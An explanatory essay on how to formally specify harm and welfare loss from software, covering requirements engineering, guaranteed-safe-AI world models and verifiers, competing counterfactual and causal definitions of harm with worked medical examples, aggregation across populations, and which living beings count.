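# Formally specifying harm and welfare loss, and predicting the long-run effects of software on living things

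## What a formal specification of software's consequences must contain

A formal specification states, in logic or mathematics, what a system must or must not bring about, precisely enough for a proof or a computation to check. Engineers write specifications for what programs compute and how machines move. For example, a drone must stay inside a given region, and a robot arm must never strike an obstacle. Specifications of what happens to living things once people use a piece of software are much less familiar. Many people would think it fair to ask a software company to ensure that "this program will not leave living things worse off in the long run". To turn that sentence into a formal specification, someone has to define "worse off", decide which living things count and for how long, and describe how the program's outputs change the world. Someone then has to establish, before release,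 that the program complies. This work draws on software engineering, moral philosophy, the science of animal welfare and the study of prediction.

### Correctness is relative to the specification

The specification of a routine that sorts a list of numbers has two clauses. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A proof of correctness shows that the routine meets both clauses for every possible input list, which testing cannot show because there are infinitely many lists.

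If the programmer forgets the second clause, a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies what remains of the specification and can be proved correct. The proof can't reveal that the routine is useless, because it shows only that the program meets the specification, not that the specification captures what the programmer wanted. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) uses the term "under-specificity" for this kind of gap between the intentions of the people who deploy a system and the concrete specification held by the people who build it.

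A specification of sorting has only two clauses, so anyone can notice if one is missing. But even the complete specification covers only numbers. A hospital could use a correct sorting routine to rank patients by their ability to pay, and the proof of correctness would still be valid.

### An app update with a billion users

Take, as an illustration, an update to an app with one billion users. The company wants to promise that no living being will be worse off for the update at any time in the next hundred years. As a formula:

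**For every i in B and every t from 0 to T: W(i, t | release) ≥ W(i, t | no release), with T = 100 years.**

Here W(i, t | release) is the welfare of being i at time t if the company releases the update. The right-hand side is the welfare of the same being at the same time if the company does not release it. Welfare means how well a being's life goes for that being. A welfare loss is a lower level of welfare than in some stated alternative, whatever the cause. A harm is a welfare loss, relative to a baseline, that an action or event causes. Almost every symbol in the formula still needs a definition.

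| Part of the formula | What needs defining |
|---|---|
| B, the set of beings | Whether it includes insects, plants and bacteria, and whether it includes beings who will exist only if the company releases the update, or only if it doesn't |
| W, welfare | What welfare consists in, and what measurement would reveal it in a user, a hen or a fish |
| "release" | Which version, for which users, and whether the effects of later updates built on this one count |
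| "no release", the baseline | Whether the old version stays in use, whether a rival's product takes its place, or whether a normal level of welfare serves as the standard |
| T, the horizon | Why the count stops at 100 years and not at one year or a thousand |
| The bar in W(i, t \| …) | A causal model that yields the welfare of each being under each choice |

A specification of a sorting routine describes what happens in one run of the program, which an observer can watch. The formula above compares two histories of the world, of which at most one will occur. No one can measure both sides of the inequality for the same being, so checking the promise would take a model, even a hundred years from now with perfect records.

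The formula is also very strict. One being's gain cannot make up for another's loss, so a single user who sleeps badly for one night because of the update violates it, even if everyone else benefits. It does avoid the need to weigh a hen's welfare against a human's, because it compares each being only with itself. Allowing a small probability of failure helps little when there are many users. If each of a billion users has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up worse off, the expected number who do is 1,000. If the cases are independent, the chance that there are none is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Habli considers it rarely feasible to avoid harm completely and so defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable risk* of harm. That requirement is weaker, and it calls for a decision about which risks are acceptable, and to whom.

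### What the software does and what the world does

Even if every term in the formula were defined, a programmer would still have nothing to program, because the formula concerns the lives of beings and a program only produces outputs. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has a scheme for connecting the two. Its best-known statement is a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. In her summary of the paper, Zave writes that the environment is not merely the most important thing about requirements, but that "it is the only thing".

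The scheme distinguishes three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* sets out from the 1997 paper. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world. Domain knowledge, K, describes what is true of the world whatever the customer wants. A specification, S, describes behaviour that a programmer can implement directly. The developers have done their job when

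**S, K ⊢ R**

that is, when R follows logically from S and K together.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked through a complete example, the software for a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The software gets a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, but none when the visitor actually enters. It can't make anyone pay, either. All it can do is lock and unlock. Facts about the turnstile close the gap:

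- Pushes and entries alternate, so there are never more entries than pushes.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, as long as lock and unlock signals alternate.
- Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push.

Jackson and Zave used these to derive a specification for the software. Whenever the turnstile is unlocked and the number of pushes has reached the number of coins, the software must lock it within 760 milliseconds. The software must also never send two lock signals in a row, because they didn't know how the mechanism would respond. If the damping wears out, visitors can enter without paying even though the proof is still valid.

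The zoo's other requirement was that anyone who has paid should be able to enter. Jackson and Zave point out that no software could guarantee this, since a police cordon or a slow queue may stand in the way. They weakened it to the requirement that the machine will not prevent entry. The app company's formula is weakened in a similar way. It requires that no one's life go worse over a century than it would have gone without the update, rather than that everyone's life go well.

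Jackson and Zave give three rules that a requirement must follow to count as a specification. It may mention only events and states that the machine shares with its environment, it may constrain only what the machine controls, and it must state its constraints in terms of what has already happened. The app company's requirement breaks all three. The app has no access to a sparrow's welfare, or to most of its users' welfare. It controls only what it displays, stores and transmits. The requirement also refers to a hundred years of future events.

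A requirement that breaks the rules can be fixed by adding facts to K, as a few facts about the turnstile fixed the zoo's first requirement. For the app, K would have to contain how a notification at eleven at night changes sleep, how lost sleep changes driving, how changed driving affects pedestrians and deer, and every other path by which the update reaches a living thing. The turnstile also has properties that hold whatever the software does, but a billion people change their habits in response to an app, so K would need to describe those responses for every behaviour the programmers might choose. For a requirement of this kind, writing K is much more work than writing S.

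Much depends on what K contains. If the sentence "the update changes no one's welfare" is added to K, R follows immediately for any program. The proof is valid but worthless if the sentence is false, and people who know the domain have to judge whether it is, because logic alone can't settle that. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the research literature, likewise reports that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge.

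### Safety specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches for AI systems with much the same structure. Each has three parts. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world outside it. The verifier is a procedure for showing, relative to the world model, that the system meets its specification, or for bounding the chance that it does not. This "specification" may be what Jackson and Zave would call a requirement, and the world model corresponds to their K. The approach doesn't depend on the system's internals, so it applies to ordinary apps as well as AI models.

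A verifier needs a world model to check relations between inputs and outcomes, such as "no user sleeps less". Without one, it can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "the app never sends a notification after ten at night". The app company's promise is entirely about outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications to contain counterfactual queries, which the comparison with "no release" requires.

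The verifier may provide a proof that the system always complies, an upper bound on the probability that it fails, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases. These guarantees differ in strength, but all are relative to the world model. Under the definition of a guaranteed safe system, the model should therefore cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too much.

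*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reasonably says that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification. One of its examples is a program that translates code from one language to another. The specification requires the new code to behave like the old and to lack certain security holes, so the world model needs only the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Another example is a system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate while keeping the ecosystem healthy, and its world model has to cover climate dynamics under different interventions. The specification for the app update covers every living being for a century, so every effect on any of their lives is relevant and the modeller can leave out very little.

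Including too many possibilities can also cause problems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour, which no one can model both accurately and intelligibly, by listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the verifier to check them all. This works when the software can stay safe across the entire set. But some of the things a billion people might do with an updated app will surely leave somebody worse off, so with a cautious world model, the company's promise would fail verification even if it were true.

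Harm is hard to specify. Formal definitions exist, but the word has unclear borderline cases, and whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many different facts about the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This would remove the need for a detailed world model, but someone would have to extract beliefs from a system whose workings are opaque, and the chatbot could still give harmful advice if its beliefs were mistaken.

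They also give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include estimates of its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is unreliable (though error can build up over a long horizon). Second, the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit.

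The second reply doesn't apply well to the app. It concerns deliberate plans, whereas an update may change lives without anyone or anything having planned it, so we can't infer from it whether those changes are predictable. The third reply seems right. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. That is a good argument for building the model when the specification is narrow, but it could just as well be an argument that nobody should make the app company's promise.

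### Codes and declarations that ask for harmless software

People were asking for something close to this promise before there was a software industry. The writer Isaac Asimov formulated his Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940, and by Roger Clarke's account they first appeared in print in the story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to "allow a human being to come to harm" through inaction. It covers only humans and sets no time horizon, but it is stricter than the formula about inaction. A company that never releases the update always satisfies the formula, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal. Under the First Law, withholding an update that would have saved someone's life could be a violation. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) treated the law as a technical problem. They asked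 how to formalise "harm", what an agent should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goals, and when it should stop a person from harming herself.

Software engineers' professional rules include a demand of this kind. Under clause 1.03 of the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint task force with the Association for Computing Machinery wrote in the 1990s, engineers should approve a program only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications, passes suitable tests, and will not lower anyone's quality of life, erode privacy or damage the environment. The clause lists meeting the specification separately from not diminishing quality of life, and the sorting example shows why it should. It also states that the ultimate effect of the work should be to the public good, but does not define when an effect is ultimate. The standard is well-founded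 belief rather than proof, and the preamble cautions that the code "is not a simple ethical algorithm".

Of the three texts, *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* comes nearest to the formula. The Université de Montréal began drafting it in November 2017, with contributions from some fifteen workshops and more than 500 participants. Its first principle is that AI systems "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings", which covers far more than humans, though probably not plants. Under a later clause, AI must not become a source of ill-being unless it makes possible a higher well-being than one could attain otherwise. The well-being attainable otherwise serves as a baseline, but the exception permits trade-offs that the formula rules out, and the clause doesn't specify whether those who gain must be the ones who suffered.

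The Declaration also has a principle of prudence, which requires developers to anticipate the adverse consequences of their systems "as far as possible" but doesn't specify how far that is. The preamble names the illusion "that we can master the future through calculations" as the first danger of AI development, so the drafters would presumably have been wary of the formula, even though it expresses in symbols much of what their first principle requires.

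## Defining harm to a single being

The formula for the app update, which compares each being's welfare with and without the release, is a version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. In its usual form, an action harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. This account is more lenient than the formula, which applies to every moment separately. If an update keeps a user awake one night but also leads her to a job she loves, it hasn't harmed her overall, but the bad night still violates the formula.

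*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm, and it works in most ordinary cases. For example, a driver who breaks a cyclist's leg has harmed him, because his leg would otherwise be unbroken. The cases where the definition fails have close counterparts in the software business, although they look contrived at first.

### Pre-emption, failing to benefit and omission

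*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The counterfactual comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, but most people think it did. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. If a company releases an update that ruins people's sleep, and a rival would otherwise have released an equally bad one, the account likewise implies that the company has harmed nobody.

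Another problem with the account is that it counts some failures to benefit as harms. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a company harms its customers whenever it charges for an app it could have given away.

Omissions are hard to handle for a related reason. If someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't, the neighbour can fairly complain. But if failing to act counts as an action, everyone else on the street who could have watered the plants has also harmed the neighbour. If it doesn't, a company that knowingly leaves a security hole unrepaired harms nobody.

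### Other accounts, and the proposal to drop the concept

On causal accounts, an event harms someone if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for her. This helps with pre-emption, since the heart attack did cause Batman's death, but we still have to decide which states are harms. Non-comparative accounts count states that are bad in themselves, such as pain, so they need no baseline. But an injury that leaves an Olympic sprinter with an average person's legs surely harms him, even though it doesn't put him in a bad state. Comparative causal accounts instead count a state as a harm if the person would have been better off without it.

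Another option is a historical baseline, which compares the person with how she was before the event. This makes data collection easier, because records from before the release would supply the baseline and nobody would have to model a world without the update. But people's lives change anyway. A patient may deteriorate while taking a drug that slows her disease, and a child may read better than last year even though an app has held back his progress. Nearly every current user will die within the hundred years covered by the app company's promise, so measured against today's welfare, almost everyone ends up worse off whatever the company releases, even if it releases nothing.

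Bradley concluded in a 2012 paper, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent concepts. The app company could follow this advice by promising only that certain welfare losses won't occur, relative to a stated alternative. That would avoid some arguments about the word "harm", but the company would still have to choose the alternative, and lawmakers would still use the word. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. They think the concept can be saved by defining causation properly, which requires a causal model.

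### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of some variables, called exogenous variables. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from the variables that directly influence it. To represent an intervention, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates every variable downstream.

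For example, let N be 1 if the app sends Ana a notification at eleven at night, L be 1 if her phone is beside her bed with the sound on, and S be 1 if she sleeps well. The equation for S makes it 0 when N and L are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the app sends the notification and Ana sleeps badly. Then L must have been 1. To find out how she would have slept without the notification, we set N to 0, leave L at 1 and recalculate S. It is now 1, so she would have slept well.

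The calculation keeps the background facts about Ana and that night fixed and changes only what the app did. If a crying baby could also have kept her awake, her bad night would no longer be enough to determine the value of L, and the model would give only a probability that she would have slept well.

### Expected loss against a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula by adding a default action, written ā. In a drug trial, this might be giving a placebo. Suppose that an agent takes action a in context x, with outcome y. The harm is

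**h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}**

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. U is the person's utility, a number for how much she prefers an outcome, which here plays the role of welfare. P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y\*, given everything that actually happened. For each such outcome, one takes the amount by which she would have been better off, or zero if she would have been worse off, and then averages. The formula for benefit, b, is the mirror image. To get the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, one averages h over the outcomes the action might have.

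Richens and colleagues proved that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default:

**E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]**

This holds because any difference in utility is either a gain or a loss, and the formulas count gains in b and losses in h. Someone who only maximises expected utility gives harm no more weight than an equal benefit, so an action that adds ten units of each leaves expected utility unchanged. Richens and colleagues therefore propose maximising U − λh, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". When λ is above zero, offsetting an extra unit of harm takes more than one extra unit of benefit.

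They applied this to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. Near the dose with the best average effect, raising the dose improved symptoms slightly but greatly increased harm. A lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her automated assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It shrinks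 or cancels the investment, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is a level of utility, d, rather than an action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

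- The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- The action, rather than some alternative action, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

Causation here is contrastive, meaning that it always relates an action and an alternative to an outcome and an alternative outcome. The simplest test for causation is the "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different but for the action. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test due to Halpern. One may hold some other variables at the values they actually had while changing the action. In Batman's case, the cannonball didn't kill him, because he was already dead. Hold that fact fixed, remove the heart attack, and he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. (Richens and colleagues deal with such cases through a separate, path-dependent version of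 their measure.)

Robin had no reason to expect the golf clubs, so the default utility is that of his life without them, and not getting them doesn't harm him. But if Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him a set at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs. Similarly, not tipping a waiter may harm him in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in a European country where he doesn't expect one.

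Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since people who disagree about whether there was harm may really disagree about the default. I think that's a fair analysis of ordinary disputes. The flexibility is more of a problem in a specification, where somebody has to choose a value for d, and they offer no general method for choosing it. A company that sets a low enough default can release almost anything without causing harm under this definition.

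The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model contains. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and Bob, who is inside, is mildly injured. He would have been hurt much worse if the car had continued. But if we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve counts as harming him. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define "strict harm", which further requires that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. If the only alternative was to drive on, the swerve doesn't strictly harm Bob. But Bob claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he's right and the model includes alerting him as an option, he has suffered strict harm.

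*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, measures harm as the utility of the better outcome or the default, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives would have been better, the largest difference counts. For example, suppose the customary tip on Alice's meal is $20, but she has only $5 and no way of getting more. If utility is the tip divided by 100, leaving $5 does the waiter no harm, because no available action would have given him more. Leaving $1 does him 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 units of harm.

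### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues introduced an example that shows how far the two definitions can differ. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients recover. Richens and colleagues report that doctors nevertheless favour the mild one, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

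Their formula captures this preference. The default action is no treatment, and utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, so expected harm is the probability that a patient dies with the treatment and would have recovered without it. This is zero for the mild treatment. The risky treatment kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10%. It also saves 80% of the half who would otherwise have died, so it benefits 40% of all patients. In agreement with the theorem, 40% minus 10% equals the improvement over no treatment, which is 30 percentage points. The mild treatment achieves the same improvement by benefiting 30% and harming no one.

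Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at recovery, because effective treatments exist, and compare each treatment with every alternative. All of the 20% whom the risky treatment kills count as harmed, including the half who would have died of the disease anyway. In their case the treatment pre-empted the disease, as the heart attack pre-empted the cannonball.

The mild treatment never kills anyone, but 20% of the patients who receive it die of the disease. If the effects of the two treatments are independent, the risky treatment would have saved 80% of these patients. Giving those 80% the mild treatment rather than the risky one caused their deaths, so it harmed 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. Since the mild treatment didn't interfere with their disease, holding other facts fixed wouldn't make it the cause of their deaths.

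We can separate the effects of the two choices by changing only one. If we keep the simple but-for test but compare each treatment with every alternative, the mild treatment still harms 16% of patients. The risky treatment now also harms 16%, because 80% of the patients it kills would have survived with the mild one.

| Definition | Harm from mild treatment | Harm from risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
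| But-for test, compared with no treatment only (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
| But-for test, compared with every alternative | 16% | 16% |
| Halpern's test, compared with every alternative (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

So the wider set of alternatives accounts for all of the change in the mild treatment's figure and most of the change in the risky treatment's. How pre-emption is handled accounts for the remaining four percentage points, and is the only reason the mild treatment is still rated less harmful.

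*Quantifying Harm* contains a serious objection to using no treatment as the default: a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Someone who only wanted to minimise harm would then prefer no treatment to the risky treatment, even though another 30% of patients would die. On the other definition, with the same independence assumption, leaving everyone untreated harms 46% of patients, because 92% of those who die would have survived with at least one of the treatments. But Richens and colleagues recommend weighing harm against benefit, not minimising harm alone. Under their rule, the risky treatment scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so a doctor would withhold the risky treatment only if she gave harm more than four times the weight of benefit. The app company's formula has no term for benefits, so it can't be used to weigh them against harm.

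Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. An officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot a man. One soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of what she orders, so the man dies either way. If the officer gives no order, Halpern's test implies that her silence caused the death, which sounds wrong. Beckers and colleagues set the case aside as a problem for theories of causation in general.

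Their definition is also harder to compute. In the worst case, computing time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough that this won't matter, but a model of the app's effects on all living things would be large.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose researchers run a randomised trial of each treatment against no treatment, with millions of patients and no mistakes. In both trials, 50% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients die, so the data are identical. One treatment harms 0% of patients and the other harms 10%, but those figures came from the description of how each treatment works, which the trials don't reveal.

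A trial shows each patient's outcome under only one option, but counterfactual harm depends on the same patient's outcomes under both. The treatment harmed no one if all of the 20% who died with it would also have died without it, and it harmed 20% of patients if all of them would otherwise have lived. The trial therefore shows only that the treatment harmed between 0% and 20% of patients. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates of those two limits more precise, but it would not bring the limits closer together.

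Researchers can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that patients who do well without treatment also tend to do well with it. This is often plausible, but Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that such assumptions are untestable in principle, because no one observes the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Data on patients' characteristics can also help when the outcome is life or death. With more than two possible outcomes, Sawant and Stensrud expect the range to stay wide.

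A software company that gives an update to a random half of its users is in the same situation. If 30% of the users in each group sleep badly, the update may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have caused insomnia in 30% of users and cured it in a different 30%.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

Even if the company could measure counterfactual harm exactly, it might not be able to use that measure to choose between more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud show this with a hypothetical example that has three options and concerns latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best: death within a year, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without side effects.

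- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die and five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half end up with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis and half recover with side effects.
- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths end up with multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis and one-sixth recover without side effects.

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics make between one-half and two-thirds of patients better off and the rest worse off, so doctors adopt them. Switching from strong to weak antibiotics makes patients better and worse off in the same proportions, so doctors switch. But weak antibiotics make between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would, so doctors following the same rule would not have gone directly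 from no treatment to weak antibiotics.

This could happen to a software company that uses the previous version of its app as the baseline. Each update might benefit more users than it harms, even though most users would have been better off with the original version.

The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Sparing a cured patient nausea counts as much as saving a patient's life. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that there is no circle if one adds up the amounts, gives benefit and harm equal weight and keeps the same utilities throughout. Net benefit then equals the difference in expected utility, and expected utilities are numbers that can be ordered from lowest to highest.

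Sawant and Stensrud recommend an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if it gives patients a lower average utility than the existing standard of care does. A good trial is enough to estimate each average, and the resulting ranking can't run in a circle. However, the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If one simply numbers the outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options have an average of 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud also give two other scales that respect the same order of outcomes and rank the options in opposite ways:

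| Scale, from death to full cure | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

One can get any ranking of the three by choosing a suitable scale. The interventionist definition also loses the distinction that motivated Richens and colleagues. Under it, the mild and risky treatments are equally harmless because both have the same average improvement of 30 percentage points, which does not show separately the patients whom the risky treatment kills.

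Statisticians disagree about whether this is a loss. *Quantifying Harm* recounts that Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating whenever the average effect is positive, whereas Mueller and Pearl would give the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit. The average effect seems to me a reasonable guide for a doctor choosing between treatments for a patient she knows nothing else about. But the app company promised each being that its life would not go worse, and a positive average effect can't establish that for each one.

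### Harm over a sequence of decisions

An app makes many decisions about the same user. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends counterfactual harm to this setting. Reinforcement learning methods look for a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation, with the highest total outcome over time. In the paper, an action's harm rate is the proportion of individuals in a given situation for whom it leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would, and its harm value is the average size of the loss.

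Li and colleagues give an example in which four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of these operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from one-half to one-quarter. To find such policies, they subtract from each outcome a penalty proportional to the harm rate, then apply a standard learning algorithm.

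To estimate the harm rate with this method, the user has to supply the correlation between an individual's outcomes under the two actions, which the data don't contain because only one of those outcomes is observed. In one version of the method, outcomes follow bell curves. Suppose that an action improves the average outcome by 1 point and that outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 under either action. The action then harms about 36% of individuals if the correlation is zero, but about 13% if it is 0.9. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a range of correlations.

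Their definition is also limited for long-run effects because the harm rate at each step covers only the outcome at that step. If a notification does no damage tonight but contributes to a habit that damages the user's health in five years, the later damage lowers the total outcome but doesn't count towards tonight's harm rate. The method also assumes that the way one situation leads to the next stays the same over time, which is doubtful for an app that changes its users' habits.

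### From one being to many

The simplest way to measure harm to a population is to add up the expected harm to each being in it. This assumes that a unit of harm to one being matters as much as a unit to another, which is debatable between two people and much harder to make sense of between a person and a hen. The sum also leaves out beings whose existence depends on which option the company chooses. Even for a fixed group of people with comparable welfare, it can be misleading.

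*Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, discusses work by Heidari and co-authors (2021) on policies that distribute risks. A policy that is certain to do one unit of harm to one particular person in a population of 1,000 has the same expected total harm as a policy that gives everyone a 1-in-1,000 chance of suffering that harm. Yet psychologists have found that people are especially troubled when all of the risk falls on a single victim.

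Heidari and co-authors suggest weighting the probabilities before adding them up. If person i has probability pᵢ of suffering one unit of harm, the total becomes w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ), where the function w overstates small probabilities and understates larger ones, as people often do. Beckers and colleagues report that governments often seem to adopt policies that minimise this weighted total.

Such weights may not explain the discomfort about a single victim, though. Suppose people treat a chance of 1 in 1,000 as if it were 1 in 200, and treat certainty as certainty. The spread-out risk then has a weighted total of 5 and the concentrated harm has a total of 1, so the weighting makes spreading the risk look worse. Spreading the risk would look better only if w shrank small probabilities.

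People sometimes discount small probabilities. Beckers and colleagues imagine that driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and that driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. Most people would still prefer a driverless car that goes at the limit, which makes sense if they treat both risks as zero.

Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Many people judge that one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. They also judge that exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death from poisonous gas is worse than one death. But they think it is fine for five million people with headaches to drive to the pharmacy, even if the drive carries the same risk, so the headaches seem worse than the risk. Beckers and colleagues say these judgements only appear to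 form a circle, because people exaggerate the unfamiliar danger of gas and ignore the familiar danger of driving.

The expected number of deaths is five in both cases, though people may well think this way. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died. Beckers and colleagues suggest that ignoring some small risks could reflect a reasonable preference, since people accept more danger from activities they consider part of normal life. That may justify a driver in ignoring a risk to himself, but it doesn't obviously justify a company in ignoring risks to other people. Giving the app's one-in-a-million risk a weight of zero would leave its 1,000 expected victims out of the total.

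The total can also be the same no matter who bears the harm. In a population of 100,000, one policy might do one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people at random, while another does the same to 1,000 members of a poor minority. Most of us would judge these policies very differently. Beckers and colleagues propose listing in advance the groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately, and adding a fixed penalty to the total if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a chosen margin.

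The choice of default matters here too. In one thought experiment, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. This conclusion holds only if the patients' current state includes the fact that they are about to die. If their default were recovery, as it was for the patients in the two-treatment example, leaving Billy alone would harm all five, and killing him would result in less total harm. The penalty could still protect Billy if he counted as a group of one, but each of the five patients would then presumably count as a group of one too, and letting them die would incur the same penalty.

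Beckers and colleagues note that when every available policy disproportionately harms some listed group, the penalties cancel out and only the sum of harms affects the comparison. They suggest the list could include all groups of up to five people. Among a billion users, some group that small will almost certainly do much worse than average whether or not the company releases the update, so the penalty would make no difference to the decision.

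## Measuring welfare in animals and other living things

The app company's formula compares each being only with itself. A weaker promise that let one being's gains make up for another's losses would need a common scale for measuring a person's welfare and a hen's. Both promises need a definition of B, the set of beings that count.

### Sentience or life

Moral patients are beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of research on AI and nonhumans, notes that people hold many views about which nonhumans qualify. Candidates include animals, sentient AI systems and whole ecosystems.

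In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued for drawing the boundary at sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A boy who kicks a stone down the road does it no wrong, because a stone can't suffer and so has no interests, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. He adds that the same amount of pain deserves the same weight whoever feels it, since species has no more bearing than race on how much a pain matters. He doesn't infer that all animals deserve the same treatment, since a hen, for example, has no interest in being able to vote.

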